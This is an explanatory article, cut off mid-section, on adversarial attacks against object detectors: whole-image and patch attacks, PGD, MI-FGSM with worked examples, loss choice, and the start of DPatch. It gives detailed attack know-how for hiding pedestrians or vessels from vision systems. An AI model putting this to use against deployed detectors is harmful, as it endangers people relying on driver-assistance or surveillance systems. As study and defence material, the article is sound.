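# Momentum and Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors

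## What does an attack on an object detector change, and how is the damage measured?

An object detector is a model that tries to find every object of interest in an image. It returns a list of boxes, each with a class label ("person", "bus") and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and inspection lines depend on such models. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the input image to make this list wrong. The detector may then miss a person, report an object that does not exist, or label a bus as a boat. Some attacks alter every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Others change only one small patch of the image, filling it with a pattern chosen to do the most damage.

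Attacks on object detectors are more complex than attacks on image classifiers because a detector predicts locations, categories and confidence scores jointly (*Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, 2026). The attacker therefore has to choose which of these outputs to target.

### From pixels to boxes

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents the correct answer for an image with J objects as J rows of five values: two coordinates, a height, a width and a class. A detector's raw output has far more rows. Most designs produce many guesses and then discard nearly all of them, and they differ mainly in where the guesses come from.

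Faster R-CNN, a common target in the attack literature, works in two stages. The detector, introduced by Ren, He and colleagues in *Faster R-CNN* (2015), runs a convolutional network over the image once, then slides a small network, the region proposal network (RPN), across the resulting feature map. At each position the RPN starts from nine reference boxes called anchors (three sizes times three shapes). For each anchor it outputs a score for "object or not" and four corrections to the box. A 1000 × 600 image has roughly 20,000 anchors, and many of the corrected boxes cover the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) therefore keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats with the remainder. About 2,000 proposals survive, and at test time Ren and colleagues typically passed on the 300 best. The second stage gives each of these a class and adjusts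 its box once more. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still calls Faster R-CNN a leading choice where accuracy matters.

One-stage detectors skip the proposals. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, which divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and, in a single pass, predicts two boxes and one set of class probabilities for each cell, 98 boxes in all. A box's confidence is defined as the probability that it holds an object, multiplied by how well it fits that object. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) also needs one pass, but it attaches its reference boxes to several feature maps of different resolution, so that coarse maps handle large objects and fine maps handle small ones. Each reference box gets four offsets and a score for every class, and NMS then removes duplicates.

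DETR, introduced by Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, uses neither anchors nor NMS. Its transformer receives a fixed set of N learned vectors, called object queries. Each query returns either one box with a class or "no object". During training, an algorithm matches each real object to exactly one query, which trains the model to avoid detecting the same object twice. N is 100 on COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 classes, according to the review *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023). The average COCO image contains about seven objects, so most queries correctly return "no object".

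To hide a person from an anchor-based detector, an attacker has to lower the scores of every candidate box that covers the person, because if only the best box is suppressed, NMS will keep the next best. DETR's training discourages duplicates, so there are fewer candidates to suppress, though another query may still detect the person.

### Scoring the boxes

To decide whether a predicted box is right, evaluators compare it with the true box using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 100 × 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The shared area is 80 × 100 = 8,000, the combined area is 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, and the IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 40 pixels, the shared area falls to 6,000, the combined area grows to 14,000, and the IoU drops to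 0.43.

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the 20-pixel error still counts as a correct detection. The 40-pixel error counts as both a false box and a missed object, even if the label is correct and the confidence is high. An attack can therefore do measurable damage just by moving boxes. Small objects are especially vulnerable because a shift of only 8 pixels gives the same 0.43 for an object 20 pixels wide.

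Average precision (AP) summarizes these hits and misses in one number per class. The calculation ranks all boxes of the class by confidence and goes down the list, computing precision and recall at each box. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP over all classes. A stronger attack leaves the detector with a lower mAP.

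A drop in mAP does not reveal which kind of failure occurred. Suppose a class has four objects and the detector finds all four with no false boxes, so AP is 1. If an attacker hides two of the objects, recall cannot exceed one half, and AP falls to 0.5. Now suppose an attacker hides nothing but creates four false boxes that rank above all the real ones. Precision is then 4/8 when the list reaches the last real object, and AP is again 0.5 because scoring tools credit each recall level with the best precision reached there or later. If the same false boxes had ranked below the real ones, AP would have stayed at 1, so an attack that adds many low-confidence false boxes may not lower mAP at all.

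Papers use the name "mAP" inconsistently. Nguyen and colleagues reserve it for an average over several IoU thresholds, while Carion and colleagues call that kind of average "AP". Many attack papers use the single threshold of 0.5 and call the result mAP or AP50, so their numbers should not be compared directly with averages over several thresholds.

### The loss as a target

No one can follow the gradient of mAP directly, since it depends on rankings and thresholds. Training uses a loss instead, and so do most attacks. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, a paper on a defence that finds patches and blacks them out, write the loss of Faster R-CNN as a sum of four terms:

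L = L(RPN, box) + L(RPN, class) + L(final, box) + L(final, class)

L(RPN, class) penalises wrong "object or not" scores. An anchor counts as an object if its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.7, or if it is the best match for a true box. It counts as background if its IoU with every true box is below 0.3, and anchors in between do not enter the loss. L(RPN, box) penalises wrong box corrections, but only for anchors that count as objects. The two final-stage terms apply the same penalties to the surviving proposals, now with the full list of classes. Other detectors also penalise class and box errors but weight them differently. SSD adds a confidence loss to a localisation loss, YOLO sums squared errors, and DETR computes class and box losses after its one-to-one matching.

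The loss is a proxy for accuracy, both in training and in an attack. Redmon and colleagues concede that squared error "does not perfectly align" with the aim of maximising average precision. In the joint training of Faster R-CNN that Ren and colleagues describe as approximate, the gradient ignores the dependence of the proposal boxes on the image, and an attacker who reuses such training code inherits the omission. Because of these two problems, an attack can raise the loss a good deal and lower mAP less than expected, though neither problem is enough to protect an undefended detector, as the results below show.

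### Two sets of allowed changes

Let x be the clean image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, let y be its true boxes and labels, and let L(x′, y) be the detector's loss on a changed image x′. The attack is then an optimisation problem:

maximise L(x′, y) over all x′ in S

S is the set of images that the rules permit. For a whole-image attack, S contains every x′ with

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

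and ε is the budget. For a patch attack, S contains every x′ with

x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i outside the patch

and inside the patch anything goes. In both cases the values must stay between 0 and 1. (Nguyen and colleagues write the problem as minimising an adversarial loss, which for general disruption is the same thing with the sign reversed.)

Whole-image and patch attacks limit the attacker in very different ways. A common budget for whole-image attacks is ε = 8/255, which lets a value of 120 on the usual 0 to 255 scale move anywhere from 112 to 128. In a 1000 × 600 colour image, the attacker can make a change this small to each of 1.8 million values. A 100 × 100 patch has only 30,000 values, but the attacker can set each one anywhere from 0 to 255. *Segment and Complete* expresses this as ε = 1 inside the patch.

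Both whole-image changes and patches can severely reduce an ordinary detector's accuracy. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) attacked a Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of photographs with 20 classes. At ε = 8/255, its AP50 fell from 80.4 to 0.1 when they raised only the classification loss, and to 0.2 when they raised only the box loss. SSD fell from 76.2 to 1.3 and 5.3 under the same two attacks. Patches did less damage. On COCO, Liu and colleagues measured an undefended Faster R-CNN at 49.0 mAP on clean images, 19.8 with a 75 × 75 patch at a random location, 14.4 at 100 × 100 and 9.9 at 125 × 125. The datasets differ, so the drops are not strictly comparable, but one would expect an attacker who controls the whole image to do more damage than one who controls only a small part of it.

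A patch in one corner of an image can harm the detection of objects elsewhere because each feature inside a detector draws on a wide area of the image, and detectors use surrounding context to recognise things. In the larger of the networks that Ren and colleagues tried, each position of the RPN responds to a window 228 pixels across. Patches are also more practical for an attacker, who can print one and stick it on a wall or a jacket, whereas a faint change to every pixel requires access to the digital image.

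### Following the gradient

The simplest way to solve the whole-image problem takes one step. Near x the loss behaves approximately like a linear function:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂ᵢL(x)

Here δ is the change and ∂ᵢL is the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel value i (the labels y stay fixed, so the formula leaves them out). Each δᵢ may be anything from −ε to ε, and the terms of the sum do not interact. The best choice is to take each δᵢ as large as the budget permits, with the same sign as its derivative. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

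x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

For a purely linear model, the step is exactly optimal, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) restates the argument for that case. The predicted gain is ε · Σᵢ |∂ᵢL(x)|, a sum over every pixel value. An invisible change can have a large effect because the small contributions of more than a million pixel values all add up in the same direction.

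*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Its attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), works well, but later evidence weakens the explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are considerably more non-linear along the line from an image to its FGSM version than along a random direction. If so, the gradient at the original image x is a poor guide to the loss at a distance ε from x.

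The remedy is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits this iterative version to Kurakin and colleagues in 2016. Starting from x₀ = x, it repeats

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

for T steps, where α is the step size and "clip" moves any value that has left the budget, or the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest permitted value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form:

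xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Π is the projection onto S, which returns the nearest permitted image. The word "descent" comes from minimisation, although the attack uses gradient ascent. For the whole-image budget, projection and clipping are the same operation, and the remaining difference is that PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget instead of from x.

Suppose a pixel value starts at 120 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient then turns negative because other pixels have changed, the value moves back to 126. Li and colleagues used this budget and step size with T = 20 steps, so each value could move a total of 40 levels, five times its budget, which was enough to reach the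 limit and reverse.

Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the attack's step size. AARD, a defended version of SSD, had a reported AP50 of 41.5 under an attack on its classification loss. Li and colleagues ran PGD on the released model with the same budget and reduced only the step size, from ε to ε/4. AP50 fell to 0.7, below the undefended SSD's 1.3. They traced the failure to a component that separated clean from attacked images only when the changes were large, so a series of small updates evaded it.

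For a patch, let m be a mask with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 outside. The step becomes

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · m ⊙ sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

where ⊙ multiplies value by value. This is masked PGD, and the projection now only has to keep values between 0 and 1. The patches behind the COCO figures above came from 200 such steps with α = 0.01, enough for a pixel to cross its whole range twice. The momentum method, MI-FGSM, changes one thing in these formulas: it takes the sign of an accumulated gradient instead of the current one.

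### What the attacker wants

Raising the whole training loss causes general disruption, where the attacker does not care which errors the detector makes. Nguyen and colleagues list more specific goals, each of which requires a different objective function.

| Goal | What the attacker pushes | Error that grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding objects | Object scores or class confidence down | Missed objects |
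| Creating false objects | Scores of boxes over background up | False boxes |
| Mislabelling | Loss for a chosen wrong class down | Both: the right label is missing and a wrong one takes its place |
| General disruption | The training loss up | Either or both |

Attacks can also target NMS. Daedalus makes boxes confident and shrinks their overlap so that NMS fails to delete them, while other attacks flood NMS with candidates to slow the detector down.

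An attack that achieves one goal may fail at another. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) describes tests of a patch in printable colours on the hulls of vessels. When the attacker had full access to the camera's detector, the patch hid 6 of 33 vessels from a small YOLO model and 8 of 35 from a large one. In 420 attempts across all levels of access, it never changed a hostile vessel's label to a harmless one.

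### What the attacker knows, and what the defender has seen

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can therefore compute its gradients and apply the formulas above directly. An attacker without that access can try a transfer attack, computing the change on a substitute model and hoping that it also works on the target. Nguyen and colleagues call the setting grey-box if the attacker has partial knowledge of the target and black-box if the attacker has none. Some black-box attackers also send queries to the target and study its outputs.

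When a detector is defended, an adaptive attack takes into account both the detector and its defence. If the defence cleans the image before detection, the attacker optimises through the cleaning step as well, which can do much more damage. With JPEG compression as the defence, Liu and colleagues measured 37.2 mAP on COCO when the attacker ignored the compression and 18.0 when the attacker allowed for it.

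A held-out attack is one that the developers of a defence used for testing but not for training or tuning. In *Segment and Complete*, for example, Liu and colleagues trained their patch finder on patches made with PGD, then tested it on patches from the momentum method and DPatch (a 2018 patch attack) under the heading "unseen attack methods". "Unseen" describes only the defence's earlier exposure; the attacker in those tests was still adaptive and attacked the whole defended system. If a developer sets a detection threshold by watching results on DPatch, DPatch is no longer held out, even if the training set contained no DPatch images.

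A test on a held-out model measures whether an attack works on other detectors, not how well a defence works. The attacker prepares a change on some detectors and tries it on one that played no part in the preparation. In such a test, the hull patch produced a miss rate of 5–8% on a transformer detector, compared with 18% and 23% on the two YOLO models under white-box access. With 33 to 37 images per detector, 5–8% amounts to two or three vessels, and according to the study, its intervals are wide.

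## How does the momentum iterative attack work?

Iterative FGSM repeats small sign steps, each based only on the gradient at the current image. If a pixel's gradient changes sign from one step to the next, the pixel moves back and forth and may finish where it started. The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) instead keeps a running sum of the gradients from all steps and moves each pixel by the sign of its sum. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao et al., 2017) introduced the method to fool image classifiers whose weights the attacker does not have. Polyak described summing past gradients in 1964 as a way to speed up iterative optimisation, and the technique is now routine in training neural networks.

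### The algorithm

The attacker picks a budget ε, a number of steps T and a decay factor μ, and sets the step size to α = ε/T. The attack starts from the clean image, x₀ = x, with an empty running sum, g₀ = 0. It then repeats two updates T times:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Here ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁ is the L1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of all its entries.

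Dividing each gradient by its norm gives every step the same size before it is added to the sum. Dong and colleagues noticed that the size of the gradient varies a good deal between steps, so without the division a single large gradient could outweigh all the others. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, describes the result as a sum of directions instead of raw values. In plain iterative FGSM the division would have no effect, because that method uses only the gradient's signs, and dividing by a positive number doesn't change them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest that MI-FGSM won, notes that other norms work too.

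The decay factor μ sets how quickly old gradients lose weight. A gradient from k steps ago has weight μᵏ in the sum, so at μ = 0.5 a gradient from three steps back has a weight of one eighth. At μ = 0 the attack reduces to iterative FGSM, and at μ = 1 all past gradients count equally. Dong and colleagues used μ = 1, about where transfer to other models peaked in their tests.

As in FGSM, taking the sign makes every pixel move by the full step, however small its gradient. With α = ε/T, no pixel can leave the budget even if it moves the same way every time, so the original algorithm needs no clipping. Later versions add clipping because it allows larger steps. At ε = 16 and T = 10, the step is 1.6 levels, and a pixel reaches the limit of 16 only if all ten signs agree. If one step goes the other way, the pixel ends 12.8 levels from its original value.

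At the first step there are no earlier gradients to accumulate, so MI-FGSM and iterative FGSM make the same update. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) measured how similar the gradients of different steps are once momentum has built up. The similarity rose quickly over a few steps and then levelled off, which suggests that the earliest steps benefit little from momentum.

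### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, the budget is 8 and T = 4, so α = 2. Let μ = 1, and suppose the four gradients are (3, −1), (−1, −1), (2, −2) and (−1, −3), regardless of how the attack changes the image. The last two columns give the total change to each pixel so far.

| Step | Gradient | After division by L1 norm | Running sum | Iterative FGSM | MI-FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
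| 1 | (3, −1) | (0.75, −0.25) | (0.75, −0.25) | (+2, −2) | (+2, −2) |
| 2 | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.25, −0.75) | (0, −4) | (+4, −4) |
| 3 | (2, −2) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.75, −1.25) | (+2, −6) | (+6, −6) |
| 4 | (−1, −3) | (−0.25, −0.75) | (0.5, −2) | (0, −8) | (+8, −8) |

The second pixel's gradient is always negative, and both attacks move that pixel by −8. The first pixel's gradient alternates in sign, so iterative FGSM moves the pixel up and down and leaves it where it began. MI-FGSM moves it by +8 because the positive gradients are larger than the negative ones and the running sum never falls below zero.

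Changing the example's numbers shows what the division and μ each do. If the second gradient were (−10, −10), dividing it by its norm would still give (−0.5, −0.5), so nothing in the MI-FGSM column would change. Without the division, this larger gradient would make the first pixel's sum go 3, −7, −5, −6, and the pixel would end at −4. With the division, the original gradients and μ = 0.5, the sum would go 0.75, −0.125, 0.44, −0.03, and the pixel would end at 0, as it does without momentum.

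With momentum, an attack can raise the loss less on the attacked model itself. To first order, a step raises the loss by the sum over all pixels of each pixel's change times its gradient. Over the four steps, iterative FGSM gains 8 + 4 + 8 + 8 = 28 and MI-FGSM gains 8 + 0 + 8 + 4 = 20. MI-FGSM gains less because the sign of the current gradient always gives the best single step on that model, and momentum sometimes leads to a different step. In a real attack, the gradients change as the image changes, so the two attacks would have different gradients from the third step on, and either could end with the higher total. The reason to use momentum anyway is that the resulting image may work better on other models.

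### Targeted and L2 versions

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer y*. The running sum then collects gradients of the loss for y*, and the image moves against them, since the aim is to make that loss small:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y*) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y*)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

A different version limits the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. The L2 norm of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and an attacker who must keep it below ε can step along the running sum itself:

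xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · gₜ₊₁ / ‖gₜ₊₁‖₂

An L2 step keeps the relative sizes of the values in the running sum, which the sign discards. In the fourth step of the example, the running sum is (0.5, −2). The sign version moves the pixels by (+2, −2), while an L2 step with the same α moves them by about (+0.5, −1.9), so most of the change goes to the pixel whose sum is larger in magnitude.

### What momentum achieved on ImageNet

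The original evidence comes from image classifiers and is now mostly of historical interest. Dong and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that seven classifiers all labelled correctly. Four of the classifiers had ordinary training. The other three had ensemble adversarial training, which adds attacked images made on other models to the training set. With ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale and ten steps for the iterative attacks, the team computed changes on Inception v3 and counted the share of images that each classifier then got wrong. Five of the seven appear here:

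| Attack computed on Inception v3 | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| Iterative FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

Before momentum, attacks that took many small steps beat those that took one large step on the attacked model but transferred worse to other models. MI-FGSM kept the iterative attack's 100% success rate on the attacked model and more than doubled the success rate of transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4, from 22.8% to 48.8%. Because the iterative attack already scored 100% without momentum, the table contains no evidence that momentum makes white-box attacks stronger. MI-FGSM still failed on more than nine in ten images against the adversarially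 trained model.

Other studies have also found that momentum raises the attack's success rate. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, measured a rise from 27.5% to 54.3% between the same two models. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, computed the attack on ResNet-34 with half the maximum perturbation (ε = 8/255). Momentum raised the success rate from 20.6% to 36.8% on Inception v3 and from 13.5% to 26.0% on Swin-T, a transformer. It added little computing time because it needs no extra gradients; their runs took 20.9 seconds with momentum and 20.7 without.

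However, MI-FGSM is now a baseline. NCS, a newer attack in the same comparison, reached 62.8% on Inception v3 but took about fourteen times as much computing time. The benefit of momentum also depends heavily on the defence. In transfer attacks from ResNet-34, momentum raised success from 30.9% to 61.5% against JPEG compression, but only from 32.1% to 32.9% against adversarial training.

### Attacking several models at once

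An image that fools several models is more likely to fool another one. Dong and colleagues therefore computed MI-FGSM on an ensemble of K classifiers by averaging their logits, the raw class scores that a softmax turns into probabilities:

l(x) = w₁ · l₁(x) + w₂ · l₂(x) + … + w_K · l_K(x)

The weights wₖ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The attacker computes one cross-entropy loss from the averaged logits, takes its gradient, and runs MI-FGSM as before.

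To test this, they attacked three of the four ordinary classifiers together and tried the images on the fourth. With Inception v3 held out, 87.9% of the images fooled it, the highest rate of the four cases. With ResNet-152 held out, the rate was 69.6%. Using extra models helped about as much as momentum. Images made from Inception-ResNet v2 alone fooled Inception v3 37.8% of the time without momentum and 69.8% with it. Images made from the three-model ensemble without momentum fooled it 72.1% of the time.

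Averaging the models' losses instead gave 81.9%, and averaging their probabilities gave 83.3%. The difference is probably due to how the gradient is divided among the models. When the attacker averages losses, each model's contribution is scaled by that model's own error. A model that still gives 99.9% to the right class has an error near zero, so it contributes little to the gradient even though the attack hasn't fooled it yet. When the attacker averages logits, all the models share one error, so that model keeps its weight.

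Ensembles also helped somewhat against adversarially trained classifiers. When the attack ran for 20 steps on six models, the three adversarially trained classifiers, each held out in turn, misclassified 23.3% to 40.3% of the images, compared with 9.9% to 18.7% without momentum. Targeted attacks transferred far less well. Even at ε = 48, only 17.6% of the images gave the chosen wrong label on a held-out Inception v3 (9.0% without momentum), and the rate stayed below 1% on the adversarially trained models. An eight-model version of the untargeted attack won the untargeted track at the NIPS 2017 competition, and a targeted version won the targeted track.

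The logits of two detectors usually can't be averaged, because each detector produces its own candidate boxes. Nguyen and colleagues describe an ensemble attack that instead minimises a weighted sum of the detectors' adversarial losses. This avoids the problem, but the detectors again contribute unequally.

### Why do the images transfer?

Dong and colleagues' explanation starts from the idea that different classifiers learn similar, but not identical, decision boundaries around an image. Near the image, one classifier may have small pockets of error that the others lack. Iterative FGSM follows a single model's gradient closely and can end up in such a pocket, where the change fools only that model. Momentum keeps the direction steadier, which should carry the image past the pocket. As evidence, they found that successive changes had a higher cosine similarity in MI-FGSM than in iterative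 FGSM. This measure is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

That measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two successive running sums share all their terms but one and would be similar even if the gradients were pure noise. With μ = 1 and unrelated random gradients of equal size, the sums after four and five steps would have a correlation of √(4/5), or 0.89. The higher similarity confirms that the algorithm does what its formula implies, but not that steadiness makes the images transfer. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum* (2022) adds some support for that link. An attack that combined ordinary momentum with a second, spatial kind had the steadiest gradients of the four attacks compared, and it also transferred better. But the second kind of momentum changes more than steadiness, so the improvement may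 have another cause.

Dong and colleagues also mention that pixels which keep moving in one direction may end up further from the clean image. In the two-pixel example, the final change has an L2 norm of 8 without momentum and 11.3 with it. Momentum seems to make the changes larger in practice too. Tao and colleagues tested this with FID, which measures how far a set of images has drifted from the originals, and attacked images scored 30.3 with momentum and 11.7 without. But size cannot be the whole explanation. One-step FGSM changes practically every pixel by the full amount allowed, yet its success rate on Inception v4 was only 28.2%, compared with 48.8% for MI-FGSM.

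*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) suggests instead that MI-FGSM benefits from adding up gradients from different points along its path, whereas iterative FGSM uses one point at a time. If so, gradients from more points should help further. The enhanced attack samples several extra points around the current image at each step, along the direction of the previous gradient. In the comparison by Tao and colleagues, it reached 47.4% on Inception v3, about ten percentage points above MI-FGSM. Averaging over points plausibly cancels quirks of the gradient at any single point, much as an ensemble does for individual models. This explanation fits the results better than the one based on pockets, though the comparison does not clearly distinguish between them.

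### Is MI-FGSM a good optimiser?

As a method of maximising the loss, MI-FGSM has a known defect, which Tao and colleagues analysed in December 2025. The sign of a number is the number divided by its absolute value, so the update for pixel i is the same as

xₜ₊₁,ᵢ = xₜ,ᵢ + ( α / |gₜ₊₁,ᵢ| ) · gₜ₊₁,ᵢ

In effect, each pixel has its own step size, α/|gₜ₊₁,ᵢ|, which grows as the running sum shrinks. Ordinary gradient ascent slows down near a maximum because the gradient shrinks, but a sign step still moves each pixel by α. If a pixel's best value is 1 level away and α is 2, the pixel overshoots by 1 level, and the next step can take it straight back. Momentum delays such reversals but does not make the steps smaller.

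Their remedy, AdaMI, divides by a moving average of past sums instead of the current one:

vₜ₊₁ = β · vₜ + (1 − β) · gₜ₊₁²

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + αₜ · gₜ₊₁ / √vₜ₊₁ )

The square, the root and the division apply to each pixel separately, and β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0, the division gives back the sign. The step size αₜ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, and Π is needed again because a step may now overshoot the budget. Tao and colleagues prove that the average of the images along the path approaches the maximum loss if the loss is concave, meaning that it forms a single hill. They defend this assumption on the grounds that the budget confines the search to a small region. The assumption is still optimistic for a neural network. The attack also returns the last image, not the average that the proof covers.

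Their results make it possible to compare the two ingredients separately. AdaGrad uses the adaptive division without momentum. All four attacks come from ResNet-34, and the figures are success rates on Inception v3:

| | Sign step | Adaptive step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No momentum | 20.6% | 21.4% |
| Momentum | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Momentum adds about 16 points, and better convergence adds one or two. The division had a larger effect on a set of Chinese traffic signs. There, momentum raised transfer from ResNet-34 to VGG16 from 4.6% to 23.9%, and the division then raised it to 32.3%. If iterative FGSM transferred badly mainly because it was a poor optimiser, a better optimiser without momentum should have closed more of the gap.

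In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, some of the same researchers (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) report that transfer falls when either attack runs longer, and they attribute this to step sizes that never decay. Overfitting to the attacked model would also reduce transfer, so the fall alone does not identify the cause.

### Choosing a loss for a detector

MI-FGSM does not require the model to be a classifier. To attack a detector, the attacker replaces the classification loss with some combination of the detector's loss terms, and the choice of terms affects the attack.

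For an undefended detector almost any term will do, as the near-zero scores in the previous section showed. The differences appear once the detector has some resistance. Li and colleagues trained two detectors on images attacked through the whole detection loss, then ran PGD (without momentum) on different terms at ε = 8/255. The scores are AP50 on PASCAL VOC:

| Adversarially trained detector | Clean images | Classification loss | Box loss | Both, weighted by class |
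| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| SSD | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |

Raising the classification loss did far more damage than raising the box loss, and combining the two added little or no further damage. This is probably due in part to the metric, since AP50 still counts a slightly shifted box as correct but not a box with the wrong class. The classification loss is therefore the sensible default for general disruption, at least when AP50 is the metric.

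The classification loss itself mixes two aims. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) writes it as

L(class) = − Σ log p(right class) − Σ log p

The left-hand sum runs over predictions matched to a real object, and raising it makes the detector miss or mislabel objects. The right-hand sum runs over all the other predictions, and raising it makes the detector report objects that are not there. An attacker who only wants to hide people should drop the right-hand sum, because otherwise part of a limited budget goes into creating false boxes.

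Many attacks use a custom loss for this reason. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) describes a patch meant to make a car's detector miss pedestrians. The paper treats "background" as one more class, so making an object disappear becomes a kind of mislabelling. Its loss is a weighted sum of the class scores for disappearance attacks and of the box offsets for attacks on position. In two-stage detectors, attacks can also target the region proposal network (RPN). Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack that lowers the RPN's object scores and raises its background scores, so that fewer real objects reach the second stage.

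### How matching and NMS affect the gradient

The detector's code has to match predictions to true boxes before it can compute a loss, and the matching rule affects how steady the gradients are. SSD and the RPN compare the true boxes with fixed anchors. The boxes and anchors stay the same throughout an attack, so each anchor is matched to the same object at every step. The second stage of Faster R-CNN instead matches proposals, which shift as the image changes.

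DETR's matching depends on the predictions, so a query matched to a bus at one step may be unmatched at the next. The attack's push on it then more or less reverses, because raising the loss lowers a matched query's probability of "bus" but an unmatched query's probability of "no object". The running sum in MI-FGSM should smooth over a brief switch, but it will respond late to a permanent one. An attacker can avoid the problem by matching once on the clean image and keeping that assignment.

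Non-maximum suppression (NMS) causes a different difficulty because it either keeps or deletes each box. A kept box passes its score forward and the gradient back unchanged, while a deleted box has no effect on the output and receives no gradient. Suppose three boxes cover the same person, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and NMS keeps only the best. An attack on the final output lowers the score of the first box but receives no gradient from the other two, so it has to suppress the boxes one after another.

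Iterative FGSM is badly suited to suppressing overlapping boxes one at a time, because each step responds only to the current top box and may let the previous one recover. Momentum should help, since the running sum in MI-FGSM still contains the gradients from earlier steps. A better solution is to apply the loss before NMS, to every candidate that covers the object, as the training losses of SSD and YOLO already do. Faster R-CNN is an intermediate case because NMS sits between its two stages. The RPN loss terms act on anchors before any are deleted, while the final-stage terms reach only the surviving proposals.

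### Confining the attack to a patch

To turn MI-FGSM into a patch attack, let m again be the patch mask:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + m ⊙ ∇L(xₜ) / ‖m ⊙ ∇L(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

The running sum stays at zero outside the patch, where the sign is therefore also zero, so those pixels never move.

The attacker has to mask the gradient to the patch area before dividing it by its L1 norm. Suppose half of the gradient's L1 norm falls inside the patch at one step and a tenth at the next. Dividing by the norm of the whole gradient would give the patch contributions of total size 0.5 and 0.1, so the first step would count five times as much as the second for no good reason. Masking first gives both contributions a total size of 1.

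The rule α = ε/T also needs to be reconsidered for patches. Patch pixels can take any value in the full range, so ε = 1 and the rule gives α = 1/T. A pixel could then go from black to white only if all T steps had the same sign. Larger steps allow some reversals along the way, as in the masked PGD patches of the previous section.

With larger steps, however, pixels reach 0 or 1 and stay there while their running sums continue to grow. Suppose a pixel has turned white after receiving 50 equal positive contributions with μ = 1. It will stay white until it has received more than 50 equal negative contributions. With μ = 0.9, the sum cannot exceed ten times a single contribution, and seven negative steps are enough to make it negative. A decay factor of 1 suits the ten short steps of the original attack, but over the hundreds of steps that a patch may need, it can leave pixels stuck at values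 that are no longer useful.

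## How does DPatch make a patch that disables a detector?

DPatch is a small square of optimised pixels that an attacker pastes into an image, often in a corner, to stop a detector from finding objects anywhere else in it. To make one, the attacker labels the patch as the only object in the picture and adjusts its pixels until a trained detector's output matches that label. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, introduced the method. (They are a different team from Liu, Levine and colleagues, who wrote *Segment and Complete*.)

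### Why a patch made for classifiers fails

A year earlier, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, had made a printable sticker that fools image classifiers. Their patch p solves

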